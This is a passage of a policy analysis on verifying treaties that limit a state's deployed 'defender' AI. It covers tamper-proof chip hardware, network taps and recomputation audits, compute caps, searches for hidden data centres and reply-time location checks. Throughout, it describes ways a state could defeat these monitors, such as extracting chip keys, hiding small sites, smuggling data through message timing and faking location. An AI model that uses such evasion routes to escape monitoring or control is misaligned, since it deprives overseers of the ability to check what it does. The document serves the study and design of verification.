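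Petrie and Aarne distinguish between verifying the past and binding the future. Suppose A promises in June that its chips will run only version 12 until the end of the year, and in January B wants to know whether A kept its word. For this, the enclosure only has to show damage. If A opened some of the boxes in September, B will find broken boxes, or chips that can no longer sign, and will know something is wrong.

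In June, however, B wants to know whether A will keep its word. If A decides to attack in September, the prospect of B finding broken enclosures afterwards won't deter it. The enclosure must therefore permanently disable the chip before anyone can bypass the guarantee processor or steal its keys. Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could do so by blowing a large number of tiny fuses on the AI chip.

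B would want this second kind of protection because its greatest fear is that A will turn the defender against it in a crisis, when A no longer worries about being caught. But A would have to install self-destruct devices in its own defences. Petrie and colleagues would separate the tamper sensors from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set them off remotely. That would protect A from a hacker, but not from a faulty sensor. If a fault destroyed several hundred chips while an attacker was inside A's power grid, the verification system would have helped the attacker. A might therefore accept seals that show tampering but refuse fuses. B could then check A's past conduct but not constrain its future conduct.

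The guarantee processor can also enforce rules, which the parties to an agreement could change through signed updates. How long a limit lasts depends partly on who may sign these updates and how quickly they can do so.

### Getting two blocs to trust the same hardware

With FlexHEG, B still has to trust the designer, the manufacturer and the keeper of the keys, but a product that both states could help make replaces a commercial one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how they might do this.

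The cheapest option is to vet a design that already exists. Commercial security modules are poor candidates, because companies design them against weaker opponents and rush them to market. Aarne and Petrie prefer open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish designs for the part of a chip that holds its root of trust, and seL4, an open-source operating-system core. B's engineers could read every line but might still miss a carefully hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, both of which were public.

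A and B could instead design the hardware together, with each side justifying every choice to the other's engineers, which would make a hidden weakness harder to introduce. This approach especially suits the enclosure, because mathematicians can sometimes prove that a small program is correct but can't do the same for a physical enclosure. But it would be slow, and it requires two hostile states to run an engineering project together.

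If the blocs can't work together, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Bloc A could not falsify its processor's output without creating a mismatch with B's. The mechanism that compares the outputs would still need an enclosure that both sides trust, so Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Countries outside the two blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs were not colluding.

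The duplicates would raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5% of the AI chip's cost to 10%. Petrie and Aarne guess that a burden of 1–2% would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations demanded it, and 20% if political leaders were strongly committed. By those figures, a chip that two hostile blocs could trust would be too expensive for a normal regulation but affordable for a serious treaty. Both sets of numbers are rough illustrations rather than estimates based on a finished design.

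A may object more to the risk of sabotage than to the cost. If a disagreement between the processors locks the device, B's processor can lock it by disagreeing. B might build in a fault that appears only under conditions B can create, and A's defender would stop when A most needed it. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in having each bloc make the security parts for the other's chips. They think this could work for enclosures but not for guarantee processors, because the maker could exploit deliberate flaws to restrict the other side's chips. The same objection seems to apply to duplicates unless A can replace or bypass B's processor in an emergency, and B would not want A to have such a bypass.

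All of these routes also need oversight of the factories, because even a perfect published design doesn't show B whether the chip in A's rack matches it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey from the same year, which found that no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

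### Checking from outside the chip

Cankaya therefore wants researchers to stop putting much effort into a processor that two rival states could both trust. He proposes instead to treat A's chips as untrustworthy and record what goes into and out of the data centre.

The recording device is a network tap, which copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the German stock exchange already uses taps to capture and time its traffic. In a data centre, a tap would hash each batch of traffic and send B only the hashes, while A kept the full recordings. B would then hold thousands of hashes that reveal nothing about the contents, but A could not alter a recording later without changing its hash.

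B chooses some of the hashes, at random or because it suspects something, and demands the recordings behind them. A feeds those recordings into an audit environment, a small group of computers inside A's building whose only outside connections are a few controlled links. One set of computers belongs to A, another to B and a third to a neutral party. Each set checks that the recording matches its hash, then reruns the computation to see whether the recorded input produces the recorded output, and screens the result against the agreed rules. If the sets agree, the audit environment sends out a short verdict. A fails the check if it can't produce a recording that matches the hash.

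B's tap and B's computers handle A's secrets, so A needs to know that they send out nothing else. A can watch the outgoing signal through an optical splitter, which in its simplest form is two glass fibres fused together. The splitter has no software to corrupt, and anyone can examine the glass under a microscope. A calculates the same hashes itself and compares them with what B's tap sent.

Conversely, A could smuggle results past the tap by hiding them in the timing of its messages or in the technical fields that accompany them. Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway that overwrites those fields with random numbers. If either state chose the numbers, it could use them to send messages, so each state first commits to a secret number. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway uses the combination.

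Recomputation is only useful if an honest repeat gives the same answer. AI chips round off their results as they add numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Cankaya solves this by having A record the details that determine the order, such as its software versions and how many requests the chip processed together. He has shown that this works for one small language model, Qwen3 4B. A defender that spreads its work over many chips would be a much harder test.

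B does not need to repeat much of the work to catch large-scale cheating. If a fraction *p* of A's computations break the rules and B checks *n* at random, the chance that B finds at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The formula does not include the total amount of work, so a larger data centre does not need more checks. This table gives the chance of finding a violation, assuming the audit recognises every violation it examines.

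| Computations checked | 1% break the rules | 0.1% break the rules | 0.01% break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

These odds are good if A is secretly training a new model, which takes a great deal of computation, but much worse if A is carrying out an attack. If A's defender carries out 10 million computations a day and needs only 1,000 of them (0.01%) to break into a hospital in B, 300 random checks would miss all of those 1,000 computations 97% of the time.

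Unlike secret training, however, an attack has a victim. If someone hacks B's hospital at 3 a.m. on Tuesday, B can demand the recordings for the hours before. If A's defender sent the commands from A's data centre, they passed through a tapped cable, so A must either produce recordings that show them or fail to match the hashes. An innocent A could use the same recordings to clear its declared defender. This seems to be the most useful thing taps could do for a defender AI, but B would get its answer only after the damage, and a hidden copy in another building would leave no trace in the recordings.

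Several practical problems remain. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway for chatbot traffic, where most of what leaves the building is a model's answer to a customer. But a defender sends commands to live machines and reacts to their responses, and nobody has shown that an auditor could replay that kind of work reliably. B would also need people or sensors at A's data centres to make sure no cable bypasses the tap. The audit environment would hold A's model weights and descriptions of unfixed flaws, so even a very small leak could do harm.

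A check could also fail because of cheating, a faulty chip or a mistake in the audit software, and the result alone would not show which. If B treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. But the checks will not deter cheating if A can always blame a malfunction. Cankaya says that the two states would need to test the system for false alarms and agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch, but he leaves the details of that procedure open.

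Zero-knowledge proofs, which confirm a result without revealing the private inputs behind it, might eventually replace the audit environment, but they are still slow. Cankaya cites a test in which proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) took 803 seconds on a single chip. At that rate, 300 checks would take almost three days on one chip. A state could manage that, but the model in the test was small, and the method would not prove that the rounding matched exactly.

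### How much of this exists

Ansari rates each mechanism by how close it is to use. "Near-term" means it needs engineering but no fundamental research, while "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres | Currently deployable |
| Attestation built on existing commercial chips | Near-term |
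| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Trusted execution environments that certify AI work for a treaty | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |

So the version of attestation that is nearly ready assumes a reasonably honest owner. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that run across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

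Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of flexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, point out that secure enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for more than 20 years. That record is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence of how the enclosures would hold up against a state that owns thousands of them and is trying to break in.

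New hardware would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all the leading designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of the most advanced AI development. If the work had begun when they published in April 2025, the change would be complete between the end of 2028 and early 2033. They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, so they also looked at parts that technicians could add to existing chips.

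Taps should be quicker because they don't require changes to the AI chips. Cankaya and colleagues think a demonstration device would cost about a few months' pay for a small team of engineers, plus fairly cheap parts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post about a proposed US-Chinese agreement to slow AI development, puts the monitoring technology for such a deal one to two years away. Its author has recommended grants for building that technology, so his estimate may be optimistic.

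Progress so far has been modest. Amodo Design, a hardware firm, has published early experiments in checking that a computer's memory contains no hidden programs, and its *Network Traffic Hashing* sets out a design for the device that would hash the traffic. *Fides* is an open-source program for testing such a device in software. Its documentation cites a status report in which Amodo graded 17 pieces of engineering work that the approach needs. Four were active, six had not started, and seven were not on track. This is a second-hand account of one firm's judgement, but it suggests that the system is more than a year from completion.

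A and B would probably combine several methods, so that A would have to defeat all of them at once. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses features inside the chips, two use devices outside them, and the other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The researchers expect states to be able to get round the technical layers until substantial further research is done. The human layers need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that can choose loyal staff and punish informers.

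Baker and colleagues also limit their analysis to thousands of AI chips running for months, which leaves out a small hidden copy of the defender. Such a copy could run on older chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate how long old chips stay useful for the most advanced development, but a model that A has already trained could run on them for years after that. Even if every new chip had a guarantee processor, B would still need to know what had happened to the old ones.

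## Caps on computing power

B would worry less about forged signatures if it could count A's chips. Even a hidden copy of the defender needs chips to run on, so a cap on computing power would at least apply to something physical. But the same chip can do very different amounts of work depending on its software, so the two states would first have to agree on what to count.

### What a cap can count

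Proposals for limiting AI are often based on the total number of operations (single steps of arithmetic) used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements. The four that give a figure would ban training runs above a ceiling between 10^24 and 10^27 operations. Such a ceiling would restrict A's next model but not the defender, which A has already trained.

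With a deployed defender, B cares about how much it can do at once.

| What the cap counts | Effect on a training run | Effect on a deployed defender |
|---|---|---|
| Total operations | Limits it directly | Little, unless the cap covers a fixed period such as a day |
| Number of chips | Slows it down | Limits how many copies can run |
| Size of a connected cluster | Limits it, because the chips must constantly share results | Little, because copies can work separately |
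| Copies running at once | None | Limits it, if the cap also covers each copy's speed |

A cap on copies has to include speed because one copy running ten times as fast can do the work of ten.

### Ten thousand chips as agents

To see what A's cap permits, B has to convert chips into agents. A model performs roughly two operations per token for every weight it uses. The number of agents that can run at once is therefore about

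*N* = *C* × *F* × *u* / (2 × *P* × *r*)

Here *C* is the number of chips, *F* is the number of operations each can perform per second, and *u* is the share of that speed the chips achieve. *P* is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *r* is the number of tokens each agent writes per second.

Suppose A's 10,000 chips are H100s, which can each perform about 10^15 operations per second, and that they achieve 10% of that speed. Suppose also that the defender uses 100 billion weights and each agent writes 50 tokens per second. A could then run 100,000 agents at once, or ten per chip. If the model used ten times as many weights, A could run only 10,000. These round numbers are illustrative. The estimate leaves out the work of reading logs and code, which would lower the total, and the time agents spend waiting for other machines to respond, which would raise it.

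The OpenAI test in which agents broke into Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents. On these assumptions, that many agents could run on 120 chips with the smaller model or 1,200 with the larger one, so even with the larger model they would use only 12% of A's cap.

### Checking the chips that A declares

The simplest check is to send people to count the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think inspectors could start immediately and could install cameras to make sure no chips leave the building. A count also protects A's secrets better than most checks, because the inspectors don't need to read the defender's logs.

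If the cap covers copies or operations, B also needs to know what the chips are doing. One way to find out is compute accounting, in which A declares every job its chips perform, B checks the declarations, and the two sides compare the total with the chips' capacity. A's 10,000 chips provide 240,000 chip-hours a day. If A can show that permitted work used nearly all of those hours, too few remain for a large violation.

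Chips could sign workload certificates recording which model produced which output from which input. B could add up the tokens in these certificates to work out how many agents had been running. It is hard to ensure that A cannot leave out a certificate.

B could also attach power meters and other sensors to the chips. Baker and colleagues list several signs of undeclared work: the declared jobs take longer or use more power than they should, or the pattern of the readings doesn't fit them. But no sensor is exact, and if the accounts could be wrong by 5%, A could hide 12,000 chip-hours a day, enough to run 500 chips, or 5,000 of the smaller agents, around the clock. War on the Rocks adds that domestic opponents of an agreement can use any remaining uncertainty to demand more assurance.

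Another approach is to connect the chips in fixed sets, so that each chip can exchange data quickly only with others in its set. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link can carry the text a model generates, but it is too slow for the gradients (corrections to the model's weights) that chips must share during a large training run.

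On the assumptions above, 128 chips could run 1,280 agents, which would write 64,000 tokens per second, or about 256 kilobytes per second at four bytes per token. A full set of corrections to 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, would be 200 gigabytes and would take about nine days to send over a link with that capacity. A could shorten this by compressing the corrections or sharing them less often, but would still struggle to train a stronger successor on the defender's chips. The defender would need a faster link for incoming data because it has to read a lot of code.

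However, fixed sets would do very little to stop an attack. Commands to a hacked computer are also text, and a single set could hold as many agents as took part in the Hugging Face test.

### Looking for chips that A does not declare

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a cap into three tasks: controlling the chips that inspectors know about, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

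New chips are the easiest to track because very few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to the data centre. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that each country declares, then using satellite images and electricity data as an extra check.

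Tracking new chips doesn't locate the ones already sold, and neither does knowing who owns them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but that would still leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for 100 defenders the size of A's.

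Analysts look for data centers by their cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that chillers and cooling towers are visible from above and indicate how much power a site can use. The whole site typically uses about 1.3 times as much power as its computers. If B saw enough cooling for 10 megawatts, it could estimate that the computers used about 7.7 megawatts. That would supply roughly 5,100 H100s at 1.5 kilowatts each, including the equipment around them.

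That conversion goes out of date as chips improve. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site in Nebraska has the computing power of 199,000 H100s and uses 237 megawatts for its computers. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects it to have the computing power of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts. Each megawatt would then support about 2.7 times as much computing, and an analyst using the old ratio would underestimate the site's computing power by that factor.

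Small sites are hard to recognise at all. A program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test, but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, and they explain the drop by how ordinary the cooling becomes:

- At 10,000 chips, a fairly small building needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place.
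- At 1,000, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket.
- At 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But if A divides its 10,000 chips equally between its two data centres, each site is below 10 megawatts, and B knows about them only because A disclosed them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if A were actively hiding a site, B could not rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

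A could also hide chips under the sea. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, asked whether a state could secretly train a model on 100,000 H100s there. They found that power and cooling would be manageable but that maintenance would be a severe problem, because technicians constantly have to reseat cables and replace failed parts. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, for example, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days. They consider underground sites or disguised factories more likely hiding places. But maintenance, the strongest argument against underwater sites, would matter much less for a hidden defender, which would not need to train anything. If one server in a sealed capsule failed, the copies on the others could carry on.

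The people who work on or supply a hidden data centre may be easier to find than the building itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, suggests interviewing cooling technicians, hardware vendors and AI researchers, and running sting operations to catch buyers of unmonitored chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list the treaty's monitoring threshold as 16 H100s. A cluster of that size is far too small for a satellite to pick out, so enforcing the threshold would depend on chip records and informants.

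### Six layers that cover for one another

In the six-layer scheme that Baker and colleagues propose, B has to confirm four things:

- A's chips did the jobs it declared.
- Those jobs followed the rules.
- The declared chips did no other large jobs.
- A has no large undeclared collection of chips.

A "layer" is a group of similar methods that could, if fully developed, confirm all four without help from the other layers.

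| Layer | What B could learn about the cap | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the work each chip did | A state can probably break the security of today's chips |
| Network taps | Whether data passing between chips fits the declared jobs | Full coverage requires redesigned hardware next to the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | Whether physical readings fit the declared jobs | Small jobs disappear in the margin of error |
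| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of extra chips or jobs | A can use a small, loyal staff |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Evidence of hidden sites or cheating | A can catch or mislead B's spies |

Suppose A extracts the secret keys from 1,000 declared chips and uses them to sign false records that the chips were idle. The power meters would still show that the chips were working. A could tamper with the meters too, but it would then need more technicians, any of whom might reveal the scheme.

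The layers help more if they fail independently. If each of six layers had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, B would catch it 88% of the time. But a small, loyal staff could defeat all three human layers at once. If those three always succeeded or failed together, they would count as one layer, and B's chance would fall to 76%. For a hidden container of chips with no monitoring devices, B's chance might be little more than the 30% from the human layers.

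Baker and colleagues also warn that a cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, which for A would probably be a hidden site. They suggest that the defender's weights could stay encrypted so that only monitored chips could read them. This might stop a thief from running a copy elsewhere, but A made the weights and could have kept an unencrypted copy.

### How ready the checks are

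The human layers that Baker and colleagues describe could start soonest, but they depend on many people taking part. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, but A could need far fewer people to run a defender it has already trained.

The technical layers need more work. Nobody has a complete method for predicting how much power a declared job should use, or for detecting data designed to fool a check that reruns the computation. Accurate monitoring might require a sensor or tap for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. If B insisted on secure chips instead, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, the researchers found $4.1 million in grants for one leading approach in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025.

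*Verification for International AI Governance*, the Oxford report, similarly rates rules on data-centre computations as unverifiable today, but it is more optimistic about the future, rating them as verifiable after five years of serious effort. It suggests that devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work, while new features inside the chips would take several years. These judgements allow for rapid gains in efficiency and for training spread over many small sites, but they assume governments are determined to make verification work.

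The two groups differ most clearly over the security features that chips already have. Baker and colleagues expect that a state could break them. According to the Oxford report, these features could support an early system if both sides inspected the hardware and then monitored it continuously. So the disagreement is partly about whether on-site inspectors can make up for a chip that isn't secure enough by itself.

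Choussat and Khoja go further, arguing that the United States and China could enforce a slowdown in AI development without new technology. They would place inspectors inside AI companies, with permission to read internal messages, work records and code. They accept that this would expose trade secrets, but they think rival states can steal those secrets anyway. This argument is reasonable for commercial research and even stronger for a simple count of chips. It is much less convincing for a defender's internal records, which would show B how to break into A's hospitals.

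### What the same cap permits two years later

A fixed number of chips can become more dangerous over time, because better methods let developers reach the same level of ability with less computation. Estimates for training vary, but reasonable slow and fast cases are that the computation needed falls by a factor of 3 or 6 each year. After two years, it would have fallen by a factor of 9 or 36. If these gains applied fully to running the defender, A's cap would change as follows.

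| | Today | After two years at 3 times a year | After two years at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that 10,000 chips can run | 100,000 | 900,000 | 3.6 million |
| Chips needed for 100,000 agents | 10,000 | about 1,100 | about 280 |
| Chips needed for 1,200 agents | 120 | about 13 | 3 or 4 |

There is no good reason to assume that the gains apply fully. The computation needed to train a model depends on its size multiplied by the amount of data, while the computation needed to run it depends mainly on its size. Developers often increase size and data in the same proportion. In that case, a model that takes 9 times less computation to train is only 3 times smaller, and one that takes 36 times less is 6 times smaller. A's cap would then permit 300,000 or 600,000 agents after two years.

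Other changes could raise or lower the result. Engineers can reduce the computing power a finished model needs to run, for instance by using less precise numbers, without changing how they train it. But newer models may write far more tokens while working through a problem, which offsets some of that reduction. The figures of 9 and 36 are illustrations of how badly a cap might weaken, not forecasts for a defender.

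B could slow this erosion in the declared data centres by allowing only version 12 of the defender. More efficient software would then need B's approval. But A needs to update its defender as attackers improve, and the restriction would not affect a hidden copy. Even if B stopped A from secretly acquiring more chips, 1,000 chips that A had already hidden could do more each year as software became more efficient.

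The states could also lower the cap on a schedule. Keeping A at 100,000 agents in the fast case would mean cutting its chips from 10,000 to about 280, and a site with so few chips would be very hard to tell from an ordinary building. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed amount of computing can hold back a capability indefinitely. They would use verification to gain time for building defences, and would slow chip production if that wasn't enough. This is awkward for A and B, because A's defender is one of those defences.

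### Borrowing civilian chips

A may also be able to exceed the cap without hiding or buying any chips. Google's Omaha site has almost 20 times the computing power of A's declared defender. If A had a civilian data centre of that size, it could load the defender onto those machines overnight, and that speed is a separate problem.

Satellite images would not show the change, because the building would look the same and might use about the same amount of power. Even in peacetime, outsiders often don't know who is using a data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it, since AI companies sometimes rent computing power under secret agreements.

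A cap on the defender would therefore have to cover every large group of AI chips in A, including those that run shops and banks. Koopmanschap and Barten state the general principle that an agreement must control any capacity large enough to break it. The cap would then require monitoring A's whole AI industry, and A's companies would have to accept it too. It might still miss consumer graphics chips. According to the Oxford report, the best of these are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

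One possible remedy is offline licensing, in which a chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed approval. A would not want B to issue the approvals, because B could then cripple A's economy by withholding them. Baker and colleagues suggest that a small, known group of A's own chips could issue them while B only watched. If each approval covered one kind of work, A could not move 10,000 chips from a shopping site to the defender without issuing new approvals that B would see. But this would require secure chips throughout the civilian economy, and B would still have to act on the warning in time.

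### Is a small defender a safe one?

Even if the cap worked perfectly, B would still worry that a few skilled agents may be enough for a serious break-in. If each agent had a one-in-1,000 chance per day of breaking into a particular power station, ten agents would have about a 26% chance of succeeding within a month. On the earlier assumptions, those ten agents could run on one chip, or on ten chips if they used the larger model. If B fears even a single break-in of this kind, no cap that it could realistically verify would be low enough.

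The case for a cap is stronger if B fears a campaign against thousands of targets. With the same odds, 1,000 agents attacking different networks would break into about one a day, while 100,000 would break into about 100. If B's security teams could repair ten networks a day, they could keep up with the smaller force but would fall behind the larger one by 90 networks a day. A cap could keep attacks slow enough for B to keep up with repairs.

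The calculation treats attacks as independent, but real attacks often are not. A single flaw in widely used software could let a small force into thousands of networks at once. But B would learn from the first break-ins and could close the same flaw elsewhere, so later attacks might fail more often. The safety a cap provides therefore depends on whether B can spread a repair faster than A can spread an attack.

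The same arithmetic applies to A's defence, which may also have to face a rogue AI with no cap. Suppose A has 10 million computers and an agent needs ten minutes to check each one. With 100,000 agents, A could check them all in about 17 hours. If A agreed to a cap of 1,000 agents to reassure B, the checks would take about ten weeks.

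## Limits on location and network reach

A cap of 1,000 agents would badly slow A's defence. A limit on reach might do less harm, because the defender could keep all 100,000 agents as long as it worked only inside A. But "only inside A" could describe where the chips are, which networks the defender can contact, or where its actions take effect. B cares mainly about the effects, and they are the hardest of the three to check.

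Suppose all 10,000 chips are in A's two declared data centres and the defender can contact only computers in A. The defender writes a patch for a popular program and posts it to a software library in A. A water company in B then downloads and installs the patch. The defender has now changed a machine in B without contacting it, and if the patch contains a deliberate flaw, the change is an attack. B's inspectors could have confirmed the location of every chip and the destination of every message and still missed the attack.

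### Measuring distance by reply time

A chip could use GPS to find and report its position, but GPS signals are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report on how regulators could locate exported chips, cites a demonstration attack that cost about $200. In another demonstration, University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting the attack. Data centres also tend to block satellite signals. IAPS therefore prefers to locate a chip by timing how long it takes to answer a message.

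B would first put a server, called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a random number to sign, as in ordinary attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

*D* = 200 × *t* / 2

A round trip of 1 ms therefore means the chip is within about 100 km of the landmark. It is probably closer, because the chip needs time to sign and cables rarely run in a straight line.

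A can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, so a slow reply is very poor evidence that the chip is far away. If A adds 4 ms, the round trip takes 5 ms and B can conclude only that the chip is within 500 km. But A cannot make the chip seem nearer, because a signal needs at least 10 ms to reach a chip 1,000 km away and return. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is close.

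This method suits a state that wants to prove its chips are on its own territory. If B's landmark stands beside a data centre 300 km from A's nearest border, any reply in under 3 ms shows that the chip is inside A. B can also use several landmarks and find the area where their circles overlap. A reveals little, since B learns the chip's rough position but not what it is computing. But like other forms of attestation, the method doesn't find hidden chips.

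Ordinary internet traffic takes indirect routes, which makes the circles larger than necessary. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that went through Stockholm and Munich and covered 11,050 km, although the two cities are about 7,500 km apart. With many well-placed landmarks, recent methods have brought the typical error below 10 km, but IAPS gives a general range of 10 to 1,000 km. The Russian exclave of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdańsk in Poland, so a measurement from a distant landmark could easily fail to show which country a chip was in.

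### What a fast reply assumes

The figure of 200 km per millisecond applies to glass fibre. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so if A built a radio link, a chip that answered in 1 ms could be up to 150 km away. B could use the higher speed in its calculations to be safe, but then many chips that were in the right place would answer too slowly for B to confirm it. IAPS guesses from some experiments with real landmarks that this could happen more than half the time.

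B could instead convert delay into distance using the speed of typical internet traffic, which gives smaller circles. But A might then answer faster than B expects by using dark fibre, a private cable without the usual congestion and detours, and so make a distant chip look nearer than it is. The rule that delay can never make a chip look nearer holds only if B assumes the fastest signal that physics allows.

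The method also assumes that A has not extracted the secret key from the chip. With the key, a cheap computer next to the landmark can answer on time while the chip works somewhere else. Without it, that computer would have to forward the question to the chip, which would take too long. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security issue for this kind of check.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a key. Their method re-identified up to 100% of the chips in small tests. These results are promising, but they are weak evidence that the method would work against a state with thousands of chips and a strong incentive to make one chip pass for another.

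IAPS divides opponents into three classes by how much they would spend on cheating and how much they would mind being caught. It expects reply-time checks to deter most smugglers, at a cost of less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Treaty verification would face the most difficult class, opponents who would spend heavily and don't mind being caught, and IAPS thinks it would need provably secure hardware or software.

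### Location checks in law and in products

Most of the current interest in locating chips comes from American efforts to keep them out of China. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips there in 2024 and 2025. She interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, whose team compared ways of locating chips after export. The team found only physical inspections and reply-time checks verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough to recommend. It then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than reply-time checks did. Feldgoise still thinks reply-time checks have serious limitations, and he would use inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

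In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require American chip makers to track exported chips. According to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. The department could choose periodic on-site audits, so a chip might comply without responding to a landmark. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that a periodic audit need not be a surprise, and a cheater with enough warning can move the evidence. B's inspectors would have the same problem in A.

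The industry has disagreed about whether chip tracking is possible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chip maker Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could track chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that they never put this assurance in writing. Foster wants the bill to pass, so he is not a neutral source, but Nvidia's own products make his account believable.

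The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the act by 11 November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The act was still not law in early December, when The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that lawmakers from both parties were trying to get it and related proposals into the final bill.

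Nvidia has moved faster than Congress on chip location tracking. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers (The Decoder, *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (firms that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about one in 200 of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's count.

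Nvidia has not announced when the requirement takes effect or exactly how audits will establish location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It has not disclosed any penalties either, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The bigger obstacle for a treaty is that the tool sends its data to Nvidia, so a rival of the United States would have to trust an American company to report on American chips. The rival would therefore want its own landmarks near the data centres.

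Some proposals go beyond checking location to region locking, in which a chip slows down or stops working if nobody can verify that it is in a permitted place. IAPS compares this to printer cartridges that work only in the region where the maker sold them. The Chip Security Act would not require region locking. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by CAIS Action Fund, which supports it, quotes a clause from the 2025 text saying that the act should not be read as requiring a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A would also have good reason to refuse region locking, because anyone who cut the connection to the landmarks during an attack could switch off A's defender, and the lock would not keep the defender's commands inside A.

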